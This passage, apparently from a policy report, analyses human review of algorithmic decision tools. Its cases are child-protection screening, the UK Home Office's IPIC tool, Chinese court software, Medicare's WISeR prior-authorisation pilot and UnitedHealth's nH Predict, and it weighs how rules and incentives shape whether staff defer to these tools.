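Critics object to the tool's results and also to its inputs, since families who use public services have more records for the model to count. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* summarises an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, which found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. In discussion groups run by Stapleton and colleagues, parents, lawyers and social workers worried that the tool widened surveillance of families and repeated existing bias. The county replied that many of these concerns did not appear justified, and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps.

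Judging decisions by how well they match the score is also somewhat circular, because the tool predicts removals, which caseworkers and judges decide. If past decisions were unfair to some families, a model that accurately predicts those decisions will give similar families high scores.

### A score with no default

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large, unnamed county in the western United States where the screening tool gives staff a score but no default. Since December 2021, screening teams there have been able to see a score from 1 to 20 with a risk label and a colour from green to red. Managers told them to treat the score as one more piece of information. Each team has a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who have about 15 minutes to discuss each report.

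For technical reasons, only morning teams could see the score. Haim and Vaithianathan compared them with afternoon teams and reported that the tool modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some others to a less intrusive assessment. It did not increase investigations of higher-risk families, and its effects faded.

This comparison is weak. The paper describes it as a before-and-after comparison of the two sessions, but also states that unreliable timestamps ruled out that design. After the launch, morning teams sent 48% of reports for further action and afternoon teams sent 37%, although the average risk score was the same. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the score reduced investigations, so the sessions probably differed in other ways.

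A second test is more informative about recommendations. Like Albright in Kentucky, Haim and Vaithianathan compared cases just above and just below each boundary between risk labels. Investigations jumped at the boundary between orange and red. At the boundary between the two lowest categories, the higher label unexpectedly led to fewer investigations, and the other two boundaries made no difference. Some teams may have read red as an instruction to investigate, but the jump could also be due to chance, since only one of the four boundaries had the expected effect.

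Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma in these results, because a tool may have little effect if staff can ignore it, but changing their decisions may require a rule. They suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk report by default unless the team overrides that default and gives reasons. Their main argument for giving the score more weight is that, in their data, it predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Allegheny tool, so this is partly a developer's case for relying more on such tools.

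They acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that the score ignores the allegation in the current call, even though the law requires staff to act on it. They also think group discussion would limit automation bias in this county, but warn that other counties work differently. In Allegheny, where a default was in force, the rise in investigations of the highest-risk families lasted at least until the end of 2017. That fits their view that a rule makes a tool's influence last, although most of those families had no flag on their reports.

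## British immigration enforcement and Chinese courts: written reasons for rejecting the machine

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, already applies a version of the rule that Haim and Vaithianathan propose for child protection. Immigration staff must explain why if they reject a recommendation from one of its tools, but not if they accept it. In 2022 a newspaper reported that Chinese judges had a similar duty in every case. The British documents describe the rule clearly but contain very little information about its effects. The Chinese rule probably never existed nationally in the form reported.

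### What the Home Office tool recommends

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) helps immigration enforcement staff decide which case to work on next and what action to consider. The International Bar Association, in *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*, calls it "AI-powered" and puts the number of people facing possible removal at roughly 41,000. But the Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, that the tool applies fixed rules and was not trained on data, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024).

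Each "business rule" includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions. The process starts with the widest possible pool of records. Managers narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool returns them in order. The Home Office keeps the rules secret, but a hypothetical rule might select people with a failed appeal, a current address and no recorded illness, and recommend that a caseworker consider arranging their return.

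The tool's scope is disputed. The Home Office says the tool does not recommend whether to grant an application, whether to grant bail or what bail conditions to set. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the London campaign group Privacy International, points to training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit. Both accounts could be true, because the tool could recommend looking at someone's bail conditions next without recommending any change to them. The ICO accepted the Home Office's narrower description.

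Even on that description, the tool affects people's lives. Someone whose case reaches the top of the list may face removal this month, while someone in the same circumstances lower down may hear nothing for a year. Privacy International found that the Home Office gave people no information about how the tool used their data, so they cannot point out that it has used a wrong address or confused them with somebody else. The caseworker's decision to accept or reject the recommendation therefore becomes the main check on it at that stage.

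### One click to accept, an explanation to reject

The Home Office released redacted user guides in October 2024, almost a year after a requester first asked for the training materials. The Guardian described the screens the following month. To accept a recommendation, a caseworker clicks "accept" and confirms that other Home Office systems are up to date. To reject one, the caseworker must tick boxes giving the reasons and write an explanation.

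Privacy International reported from the released documents that caseworkers also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that both differences push staff towards accepting recommendations. It asks what would stop officials with targets and a backlog from "rubberstamping" them when rejecting takes more work.

The time limits could influence staff in either direction. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation too quickly has less time to act on later doubts, so careless acceptances are harder to correct. But a hesitant caseworker may be more willing to reject a recommendation if the rejection is easy to reverse. If managers are usually the ones who reopen rejections, the longer window gives them more time to overturn dissent.

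It is also uncertain whether accepting a recommendation takes less effort than rejecting one, even though staff must explain a rejection. An accepted recommendation takes effect only when staff enter the action in the main casework system. The Home Office presents this as a safeguard, but it may make accepting more work overall. If entering the action takes ten minutes and explaining a rejection takes two, a tired caseworker has a reason to reject.

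Whether anyone would respond to that incentive depends on what managers count. The Home Office says it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, but it could still have targets for the number of actions started or cases closed. If it does, a rejection takes time and adds nothing to the total, just as questioning a Robodebt notice did for Australian staff.

### The complaint and the Home Office's position

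Privacy International submitted its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the ICO on 18 August 2025. The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool, which helps staff review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Privacy International alleges that human review is so weak that some decisions may in practice be fully automated, which data protection law restricts. Its other claims include secrecy, excessive use of personal data and the lack of a clear legal basis.

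The argument about IPIC rests largely on what Privacy International calls "design nudges", meaning the one-sided explanation and the unequal time limits. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* adds that managers can filter cases by nationality, which it says may discriminate. The Home Office had already withdrawn another algorithm in 2020, under threat of legal action, because it treated visa applicants differently by nationality.

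The tagging tool gives its reviewers less discretion. According to Privacy International, they can only accept or reject a recommendation, which is typically either to keep the ankle tag or to move the person to a portable tracking device. An automatic "harm score" also sets the minimum time on the tag. ICE's software in the United States similarly stopped recommending release, although officers could still order it. If the British reviewers cannot choose to end tracking, asking them for better reasons would not help someone who should not be tracked.

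Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Home Office used the tagging tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. Working out how long each review took would require knowing how many people did them.

In 2024, before the complaint, the Home Office told the ICO that a person reviews every IPIC recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. The ICO accepted this and found support for it in the redacted user guides.

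That ruling is weak evidence about what happens in practice. The ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, and agreed that it could because the details might help people evade immigration controls. The ICO did not watch caseworkers or examine a sample of their decisions. Workload can discourage staff from rejecting recommendations even when a user guide encourages them to do so. Privacy International's evidence is limited in a similar way, since it consists mostly of documents about how the tools should work.

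The ICO does not seem to have ruled on the 2025 complaint. Computer Weekly's headline described an ICO investigation, but the article quoted no statement from the ICO, and Privacy International's page on the complaint listed no outcome as of May 2026. Privacy International has won on a related issue before, when the ICO found that the Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive GPS tagging was and issued it a formal warning.

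The Home Office does not appear to have published how often its staff accept IPIC's recommendations. An acceptance rate would be more informative here than in most offices because the rules deliberately start from a wide pool of records. Unless managers have filtered the list very well, careful staff should find a fair number of unsuitable cases, so a rate close to 100% would be a warning sign, though not proof of deference. Separate rates for each rule would help, because an average could hide one bad rule.

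### The reported rule in Chinese courts

In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that the law required Chinese judges to consult AI in every case. If they rejected its recommendation, the newspaper said, they had to explain why in writing so that auditors would have a record. Other outlets repeated the claim.

The report drew on an article in *Strategic Study of CAE*, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Its lead author, Xu Jianfeng, ran the information centre of China's Supreme People's Court. The centre was responsible for the courts' software, so Xu was well placed to know what the system could do but also had an interest in presenting it as complete and widely used. The software searched for similar cases, suggested relevant laws, drafted documents and checked judgments for apparent errors. It predated the language models that some Chinese courts have since adopted.

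The newspaper did not identify the law. The closest published rule is 2020 guidance from the Supreme People's Court, which requires judges to search for similar past cases only in certain situations, such as when the law is unclear or a senior judge asks for a search. If a prosecutor or one of the parties relies on one of that court's official "guiding cases", the judge must explain in the judgment whether they followed it. The guidance does not require judges to justify disagreeing with software.

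In December 2022, five months after the newspaper report, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion stating that AI must never replace judges, however advanced it becomes, and that judges make the rulings and bear responsibility for them. The opinion also gives users the right to choose whether to use AI assistance and to stop using it at any time, which is hard to reconcile with requiring judges to consult AI in every case.

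The newspaper may have reported a description of the software as a legal duty, or some courts may have had local rules that the opinion later overrode. Either way, the 2022 account is not good evidence that China has a national AI approval rule today.

The December opinion could still put indirect pressure on judges. It allows courts to use AI's results in supervising judges, and it supports software that warns when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. A judge may therefore be free to ignore the software but still have to explain the decision if a supervisor receives an alert, even though no rule requires written reasons for rejecting the AI's result.

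In March 2026 the court's president said that only judges bear judicial responsibility, which is consistent with a 2015 policy that makes judges answerable for the quality of their cases for life. In principle, this gives them a strong reason to check what the software proposes, because they cannot pass formal responsibility to it. But it doesn't determine whose decisions get reviewed, and supervisors may pay more attention to judges who depart from the usual result.

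Research on Chinese courts covers the systems in more detail than how often judges reject their advice. In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) describe how courts came to use automated analysis to monitor judges and standardise their decisions. They found that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested, and warned that the technology could weaken judges' authority. These flaws in the data and algorithms give judges reason to doubt the software, but we cannot infer from them whether judges who doubt it go against it. The bail studies found that American judges often reject recommendations, but those judges do not have supervisors who are alerted each time, so the finding may not apply to Chinese courts.

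### How a duty to explain rejections discourages them

Writing an explanation takes time, and Beck and colleagues found that even a few seconds of extra work reduced both good and bad objections. A written reason also makes the disagreement easier to find later, which can discourage dissent even if writing takes no time and the penalty for a mistake is the same whichever way the person decides.

In a made-up example, a supervisor reviews 20% of the decisions that reject the machine's answer and 2% of those that accept it. Each case has two possible answers, a review catches any mistake, and every mistake carries the same penalty. In one case, a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the machine is wrong.

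If the judge accepts the machine's answer, there is a 70% chance of being wrong and a 2% chance of a review, so the chance of getting into trouble is 1.4%. If the judge rejects it, there is a 30% chance of being wrong and a 20% chance of a review, so the chance of trouble is 6%. A judge who cared only about staying out of trouble would therefore accept an answer that is probably wrong. Rejection would be safer only if the judge were more than about 91% sure that the machine had made a mistake. If the supervisor reviewed both kinds of decision equally often, anything over 50% would be enough.

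In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people defer because a mistake has worse consequences for them if they made it against advice. Here the consequences are the same, but people defer because supervisors are more likely to notice a mistake made against advice. An organisation that promised to treat both kinds of mistake alike would not solve this problem if it still mainly reviewed rejections.

The record can also protect the person who writes it. A caseworker who noted at the time that the address was out of date is in a much better position than one who rejected the recommendation without explanation. Whether written reasons increase or reduce the fear of blame depends on how supervisors use them, which staff will quickly learn from what happens to colleagues.

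Having to answer for accuracy can make people check a machine more carefully. But when caseworkers must explain only their rejections, they can avoid explaining anything by accepting the recommendation. The extra thought goes into decisions where they have already found a reason to doubt the machine, and not into routine acceptances, where automation bias is most likely to go unnoticed.

IPIC recommends enforcement action, so a caseworker must justify leaving someone alone but not proceeding against them. If a court applied the same rule to recommended sentences, judges would have to justify both lighter and heavier sentences than the one recommended.

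### How the same duty can expose a faulty tool

Written explanations can show managers why a caseworker rejected a recommendation, not only that it was rejected. Privacy International notes that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If fifty caseworkers in different offices reject recommendations because the photograph shows somebody else, their explanations let managers see that the rejections are connected and suggest a database fault that no single caseworker could have identified.

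In a 2023 reply to the person who had requested the documents, which the ICO later quoted, the Home Office said that it checks IPIC's data and business rules once a year, using a random sample. Rejections arrive every working day, so reading the explanations for them could reveal a fault months before the next check.

An invented example shows how the benefit can outweigh the lost dissent. An office receives 1,000 recommendations a quarter, of which 100 are wrong. Staff reject 60 of the wrong ones when they don't have to explain their rejections, but only 40 when they do. If managers read the explanations, find a common fault and fix it at the end of the first quarter, the number of wrong recommendations halves.

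| | Wrong recommendations accepted in the first quarter | In each later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation needed | 40 | 40 |
| Explanation needed, nobody reads it | 60 | 60 |
| Explanation needed, managers fix the fault | 60 | 30 |

The office that fixes the fault makes 20 extra errors in the first quarter and avoids 10 in each later quarter, so it has offset the extra errors by the end of the third. The office that files the explanations away makes 20 extra errors every quarter for as long as the rule lasts. The table leaves out other benefits the rule may have in both offices, such as fewer rejections of good recommendations.

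The explanations can reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Beck and colleagues' participants missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot, and errors like those would never enter the record. If having to explain a rejection also discourages staff from rejecting recommendations they doubt, the record loses some of its most useful entries.

The length of the required explanation also affects both how often people reject recommendations and how much managers can learn when they do. Kentucky's judges needed only a couple of words to reject a recommendation, and they did so often, but the designers of a risk score could learn almost nothing from entries like "flight risk". Requiring a full page would produce better explanations, but fewer people would write them. The Home Office's combination of tick boxes and written text is a reasonable compromise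 in principle, since managers can count how often each box is ticked and read the text when one suddenly becomes common.

ICE, which also asked officers for reasons only when they disagreed with its tool, did change the tool in response to recorded objections. But most of the objections favoured detention. Revising a tool to match officers' objections builds in their mistakes as well as their knowledge, and nobody established that the changes made this one more accurate.

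At the Allegheny County hotline, by contrast, frequent overrides did not lead to a quick repair of the faulty scores.

On this evidence, the case for requiring reasons only when staff reject the tool's recommendation depends heavily on whether managers read those reasons and can change the tool. The requirement discourages staff from disagreeing as soon as they see the extra box on the screen, whether or not managers act on what they write. An organisation that cannot name a fault it has fixed because of a written rejection should assume that the rule is mostly suppressing disagreement.

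### Evidence that would show which effect is larger

To test this, the Home Office could run a three-month trial in which a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers could reject IPIC's recommendations without an explanation, while the other half still had to give one. Experienced reviewers would then assess a random sample of cases from both groups without seeing the tool's recommendation or the caseworker's decision. If the caseworkers who had to explain rejections accepted more of the recommendations that the reviewers considered wrong, the difference would measure how many good rejections the rule suppresses. The comparison would also show how many bad rejections it prevents.

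If a tenth of recommendations are wrong and staff accept 40% of those wrong recommendations in one group and 60% in the other, a sample of about 950 cases per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would need somewhat more in practice, because decisions by the same caseworker tend to be similar. The reviewers' judgement would be an imperfect standard, because experienced officials can disagree about which case deserves priority.

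To measure the record's benefit, the Home Office would have to find out what prompted each correction to a rule or database. It could then estimate how many wrong recommendations each correction prevented, and how many of them staff would otherwise have accepted. If the annual check would have led to the same correction later, only the benefit from the months before that check should count. Comparing the two groups of caseworkers would not reveal this benefit, because it could take longer than three months to appear and fixing a fault would help both groups.

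Chinese courts could compare the rulings judges draft before seeing the software's result with their final rulings. A court that introduced deviation warnings in some divisions earlier than in others could also check whether judges in the earlier divisions began to change their drafts more often. If appeal judges use the same software, reversals could fall because both courts are following it, so fewer reversals wouldn't prove that rulings had improved.

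## Health insurance in the United States: AI-assisted approval and targets that tie reviewers to a prediction

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means that the insurer must approve a procedure, test or drug in advance and may refuse to pay if the doctor goes ahead without approval. Insurers use it to avoid paying for treatment that is useless, unsafe or fraudulent. It can also delay or block treatment that patients need, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF.

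Both forms of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, now use AI-assisted review. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for care directly and has rarely required advance approval, but a pilot called WISeR has technology companies review doctors' requests. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage, and virtually all members need advance approval for some services. Medicare Advantage patients have sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need rehabilitation, and over an alleged target for staff to keep close to its estimates.

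### From a doctor's request to Medicare's payment

WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is planned to run through 2031. It covers about a dozen kinds of treatment that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. KFF found that about 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of these treatments under traditional Medicare in 2024.

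The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, describes the process in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The doctor's office sends a request with the patient's recent notes, test results, earlier treatments and the reason the procedure is necessary. One private company handles the requests for each state. The office can send the request directly to that company or to the regional contractor that pays Medicare claims, which forwards it.

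The company then checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. For example, a rule might cover an injection only if the pain has lasted a month and the patient has tried physiotherapy. If the records show both, the software can approve the request by itself, and CMS wants this to happen wherever possible. CMS invited companies to use AI and machine learning, but the public knows little about the systems they chose, so it is unclear how many use modern AI and how many mostly apply fixed rules.

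The software cannot refuse a request alone, because a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS presents this review as a safeguard against wrongful denials. A wrong approval costs Medicare money, while a wrong refusal may leave a patient in pain. Human review is less dependable elsewhere in health insurance. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes AI systems that help insurers make coverage decisions, often without any human involvement.

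The extra human step therefore comes before a decision against the patient, the reverse of the Home Office's rule for immigration staff. But the clinician sees only requests that the software did not approve, and so may doubt a request before reading it. The rule also does not specify how long the clinician must spend on each one.

The company normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. The doctor can instead treat the patient anyway, after giving them written notice that Medicare may not pay. Medicare will then deny the claim, and only then can the doctor or patient formally appeal, after the treatment has happened and somebody has taken the risk of paying for it.

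Doctors may skip advance approval, but the same company then reviews the patient's records after the treatment and before Medicare pays, so the doctor does the work without knowing whether Medicare will pay for it. Medicare previously reviewed only a small share of claims this way. For this reason, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, concluded in its legal decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that doctors' participation is largely involuntary, although CMS calls prior authorisation optional.

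The claims contractor has even less choice than the doctor. It formally approves or denies each claim, but it must follow the company's decision. GAO concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

### Paying companies from the money Medicare does not spend

Medicare pays its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays WISeR companies a percentage of the spending their reviews avert. According to a CMS factsheet quoted by GAO, the payments are "calculated from requests that did not result in a paid claim." A company therefore earns more when it refuses more requests, as long as those refusals are not later reversed.

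CMS has tried to limit the companies' temptation to refuse requests. A company loses its payment for a refusal that the doctor or patient overturns on appeal. It must handle resubmissions at its own expense and is paid only once per patient, however many times a request is resubmitted. CMS also audits decisions, lowers payments to companies with poor quality scores, and can remove a company that is often wrong.

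The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the programme, reported in September 2026 that a low quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5 to 10%. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company earns $1,000,000 from correct refusals, while a careless one earns the same amount from correct refusals plus $200,000 from wrongful ones that nobody overturns. After a 10% cut, the careless company gets $1,080,000, still more than the careful one. The cut would remove this advantage only if the wrongful refusals brought in less than about $111,000.

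The example leaves out the cost of resubmissions and the risk of losing a contract that could last years, and either could outweigh the extra $80,000. It does show that the quality score is a weak deterrent by itself. Whether wrongful refusals are profitable depends largely on how often doctors challenge them, because an unchallenged refusal costs the company nothing.

CMS pays the company, not the clinician who signs the decision. The incentive can affect a particular decision only through the company's choices, such as how readily its software approves requests, how many files each clinician must review in a day, and which clinicians it promotes. EFF's account of the records describes no refusal quota for individual clinicians.

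### Approvals and delays in the first months

CMS does not appear to have published an approval rate for the whole programme. The best-known figures come from Texas, where Cohere Health reviews requests. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that about 62% of requests there were approved on first submission and 84% after physician review. In Medicare Advantage, insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, but those requests covered a different mix of treatments.

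Of every 100 requests in Texas, 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those were approved later. If clinicians had simply refused every request the software could not approve, the approval rate would have stayed near 62%. This is the best sign so far that human review in WISeR can change the outcome. It is still unclear why the 22 requests were approved later. Clinicians may have disagreed with the software, or doctors may have sent a missing document that would have satisfied the software too. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors get used to the paperwork, which suggests that missing documents explain part of the gap. The figures also don't show whether the other 16 requests should have been refused.

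Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) warns that these early figures from one state may not represent the programme, and records from elsewhere support that caution. According to EFF, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. Doctors can resubmit without limit, so some patients may be counted more than once. Even so, a company that refuses most requests for treatments doctors had been giving routinely is either finding an extraordinary amount of waste or applying the rules too strictly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, drawing on letters that EFF's lawsuit made public, reports that CMS itself wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether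 the company was following the programme's guidance.

CMS sent warnings or demands to four of the six companies in those months, and many of these concerned delays more than medical judgement. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in early February, some for as long as 23 days. In Arizona, CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. One request in the records that EFF obtained went unanswered for 83 days. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

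Patients faced delays whether or not their treatment was eventually approved. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had been driving two and a half hours to a clinic every quarter for a spinal injection. In February the clinic unexpectedly told him that he needed approval first, so he went home and returned about a month later, driving ten hours in total for one injection. Hanson reports that in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

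About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. In March, Ohio doctors were still complaining of long waits, including one of more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare requires before it will pay. If Innovaccer kept to its plan, some patients waited weeks for an approval that was certain, which means an approval rule can delay decisions even when no request will be refused.

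### Whether doctors are asking for less

An approval rule may change what people propose as well as what is approved. The first independent study of WISeR, by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University, offers some evidence on this but does not settle it. They used electronic health records from 2024 to mid-2026 to compare how often patients received the targeted treatments in the six pilot states and elsewhere. Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, than trends elsewhere would predict. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Levin-Scherz (2026) adds in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*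 that treatments WISeR did not target showed no significant change, so a general fall in medical care in those states is an unlikely explanation.

The study counted the treatments patients received, not the requests doctors made. If a patient did not get an injection, the company may have refused it, the patient may still have been waiting, or the doctor may never have asked. Only the last would show doctors adapting their requests to what the reviewer will accept.

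Refusals alone could explain the whole drop if every state ended up refusing 16% of requests, as Texas did, and doctors asked for as much treatment as before. But Levin-Scherz points out that the records were not limited to Medicare patients. If people covered by WISeR would normally receive half of the injections in the data, and everyone else's treatment stayed the same, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among those covered. A 16% refusal rate would explain only about half of that fall, and the rest would have to come from delays or from requests that doctors never sent. The 50% share is invented for illustration, so this does not show that doctors are holding back requests. CMS could find out whether they are by publishing the number of first requests each month alongside the number of these treatments that traditional Medicare paid for before the pilot.

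Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting rapidly. They could be learning which documents to attach, which would also explain why the gap narrowed after three months. Neprash stresses that the study cannot show whether the lost treatments were wasteful or necessary. If most were wasteful, doctors who stopped asking for them are doing what the programme was meant to make them do.

A planned exemption would give doctors a direct reason to request less. CMS intended to start exempting doctors in 2026 if the companies consistently approved their requests, and PYMNTS gives the threshold as 90%. Suppose a doctor sends 80 clear requests, all approved, and 30 doubtful ones, half of which are approved. That makes 95 approvals out of 110, or 86%. If the doctor drops ten of the doubtful requests, the rate rises to 90 out of 100 and the doctor qualifies for the exemption, but five of those ten patients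 would have got approval. The exemption is a sensible way to spare careful doctors a burden, but until they earn it, the threshold is something close to a conformity target.

Lower Medicare spending in the pilot states will not resolve the dispute either, because a separate national cut in the price of skin substitutes took effect on the same day as WISeR. KFF calculates that skin substitutes accounted for 83% of 2024 spending on the WISeR treatments, and CMS estimates that the price cut will reduce spending on them by nearly 90%.

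### The dispute in Congress

CMS launched WISeR through a notice that it did not submit to Congress. The health department argued that the notice was only guidance and left Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. GAO rejected this argument in May 2026, reasoning that a new decision-maker, new technology and a new way of paying reviewers could all change which claims succeed, even if the written criteria stay the same. It concluded that Congress should have received the notice before it took effect.

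GAO's decision let opponents seek a quick vote on repeal, but in July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up the resolution. Some Republicans also oppose WISeR. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have barred federal money for it. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the programme running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill gives opponents another chance to block the funding. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

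The outcome could also affect cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. EFF found a CMS planning document from June 2025 that lists them among services the programme might add in later years. Delays of several weeks would do much more harm to patients who need these services than to those waiting for back injections.

### nH Predict and the alleged 1% target

WISeR makes the treating doctor wait for an outside reviewer. The dispute over nH Predict is about whether an insurer left reviewers free to disagree with its software.

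Older patients often move from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation before they go home. A Medicare Advantage insurer approves the stay and later decides when to stop paying. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed nH Predict, which estimates how long the stay will last. It is a statistical prediction tool, not a language model. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of about six million earlier patients.

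In Albright's terms, the tool's output is a prediction, not a recommendation. An estimate of 17 days does not show whether a particular patient can safely go home on day 18. If the estimate is the midpoint for similar patients, half of them will need longer. Someone has to decide what to do when a patient's recovery differs from the estimate, and the lawsuit concerns how much freedom UnitedHealth's staff had to make that decision.

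The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, was among those who sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more, and that the family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died. It also alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override treating doctors, told staff to keep stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees, Ross and Herman had reported that managers tightened the target from 3% to 1%. Their reporting gives the allegation some support, but none of the court rulings described here tested it.

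UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell doctors and families what care a patient may need, and says its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This does not fully answer the allegation, because managers can still judge staff by how closely they follow a tool that is only a guide in the written procedure, as in the fifth of the caseworker's rules.

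If the target existed as alleged, it left reviewers very little room to depart from the prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Because insurers approve whole days, reviewers would have had to match the prediction exactly if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to a reviewer's average instead, a reviewer with 50 patients and an average prediction of 20 days could have exceeded the 1,000 predicted days by 10 in total. One patient who needed ten extra days because of an infection would have used the whole allowance, unless another patient left earlier than predicted.

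Such a target would be unreasonable even if the tool were accurate. Suppose nH Predict were right on average, and patients' real needs varied around its estimates with a standard deviation of six days. A reviewer who gave each of 50 patients exactly the time they needed would land within 1% of the predicted total only about one time in five. To meet the target regularly, the reviewer would have to decide some cases by the estimates rather than by the patients' recovery.

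A target like this could also make the tool look more accurate than it is. If staff end stays on the predicted day, the records will show that patients stayed for about as long as predicted. Anyone who later used those records to check or update the tool would wrongly conclude that it had predicted well, when the stays matched because staff had followed the predictions.

### What the court and the Senate have established

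In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The contract claim survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A court can examine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's coverage criteria. The outcome may therefore depend on what counts as a human making the decision, and a person's signature alone might not qualify.

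At that stage a judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling did not find that UnitedHealth broke the promise. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal material to the plaintiffs. That order is not a finding against UnitedHealth either, but the material may show whether the plaintiffs' account of the target is correct.

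Investigators for a Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The subcommittee made no findings about the target. The rise is well documented, but its cause is less clear, because the company changed several things in those years and the pandemic affected who needed this care. Other insurers have faced similar complaints. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) describes a rise in reported AI-assisted blanket denials, which has led to lawsuits and congressional investigations.

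### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The lawsuit's most quoted figure is easy to misread because it covers only refusals that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that more than 90% of these were reversed, and describes this as the tool's error rate. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the figure may not hold for refusals in general.

If the insurer refused 10,000 requests and 0.2% of the patients appealed, there would be 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed at a 90% success rate. The other 9,980 refusals would remain unexamined. The share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow that range, because patients do not appeal at random. Those with the strongest cases, or with a relative who has time to help, are more likely to appeal.

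A reversal does not always mean the original refusal was wrong. The patient may have supplied a new document or become sicker since the refusal, or the insurer may have decided the case was not worth contesting. A refusal may also have been wrong even if nobody reversed it.

Random sampling gives a much better estimate of how often refusals are wrong. In a 2022 report, the health department's inspector general examined a random sample of requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. About 13% of the sampled requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered many insurers and kinds of treatment, so it does not give an error rate for nH Predict, but it shows that the error rate among all refusals can be far from the rate among appealed refusals.

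Even the 13% figure covers only refusals, so it is not an error rate for all decisions. If an insurer approved 40,000 requests and refused 10,000, including 1,300 wrongly, the wrongful refusals would be 2.6% of its decisions. Its overall error rate would also include wrongful approvals, whose number is unknown.

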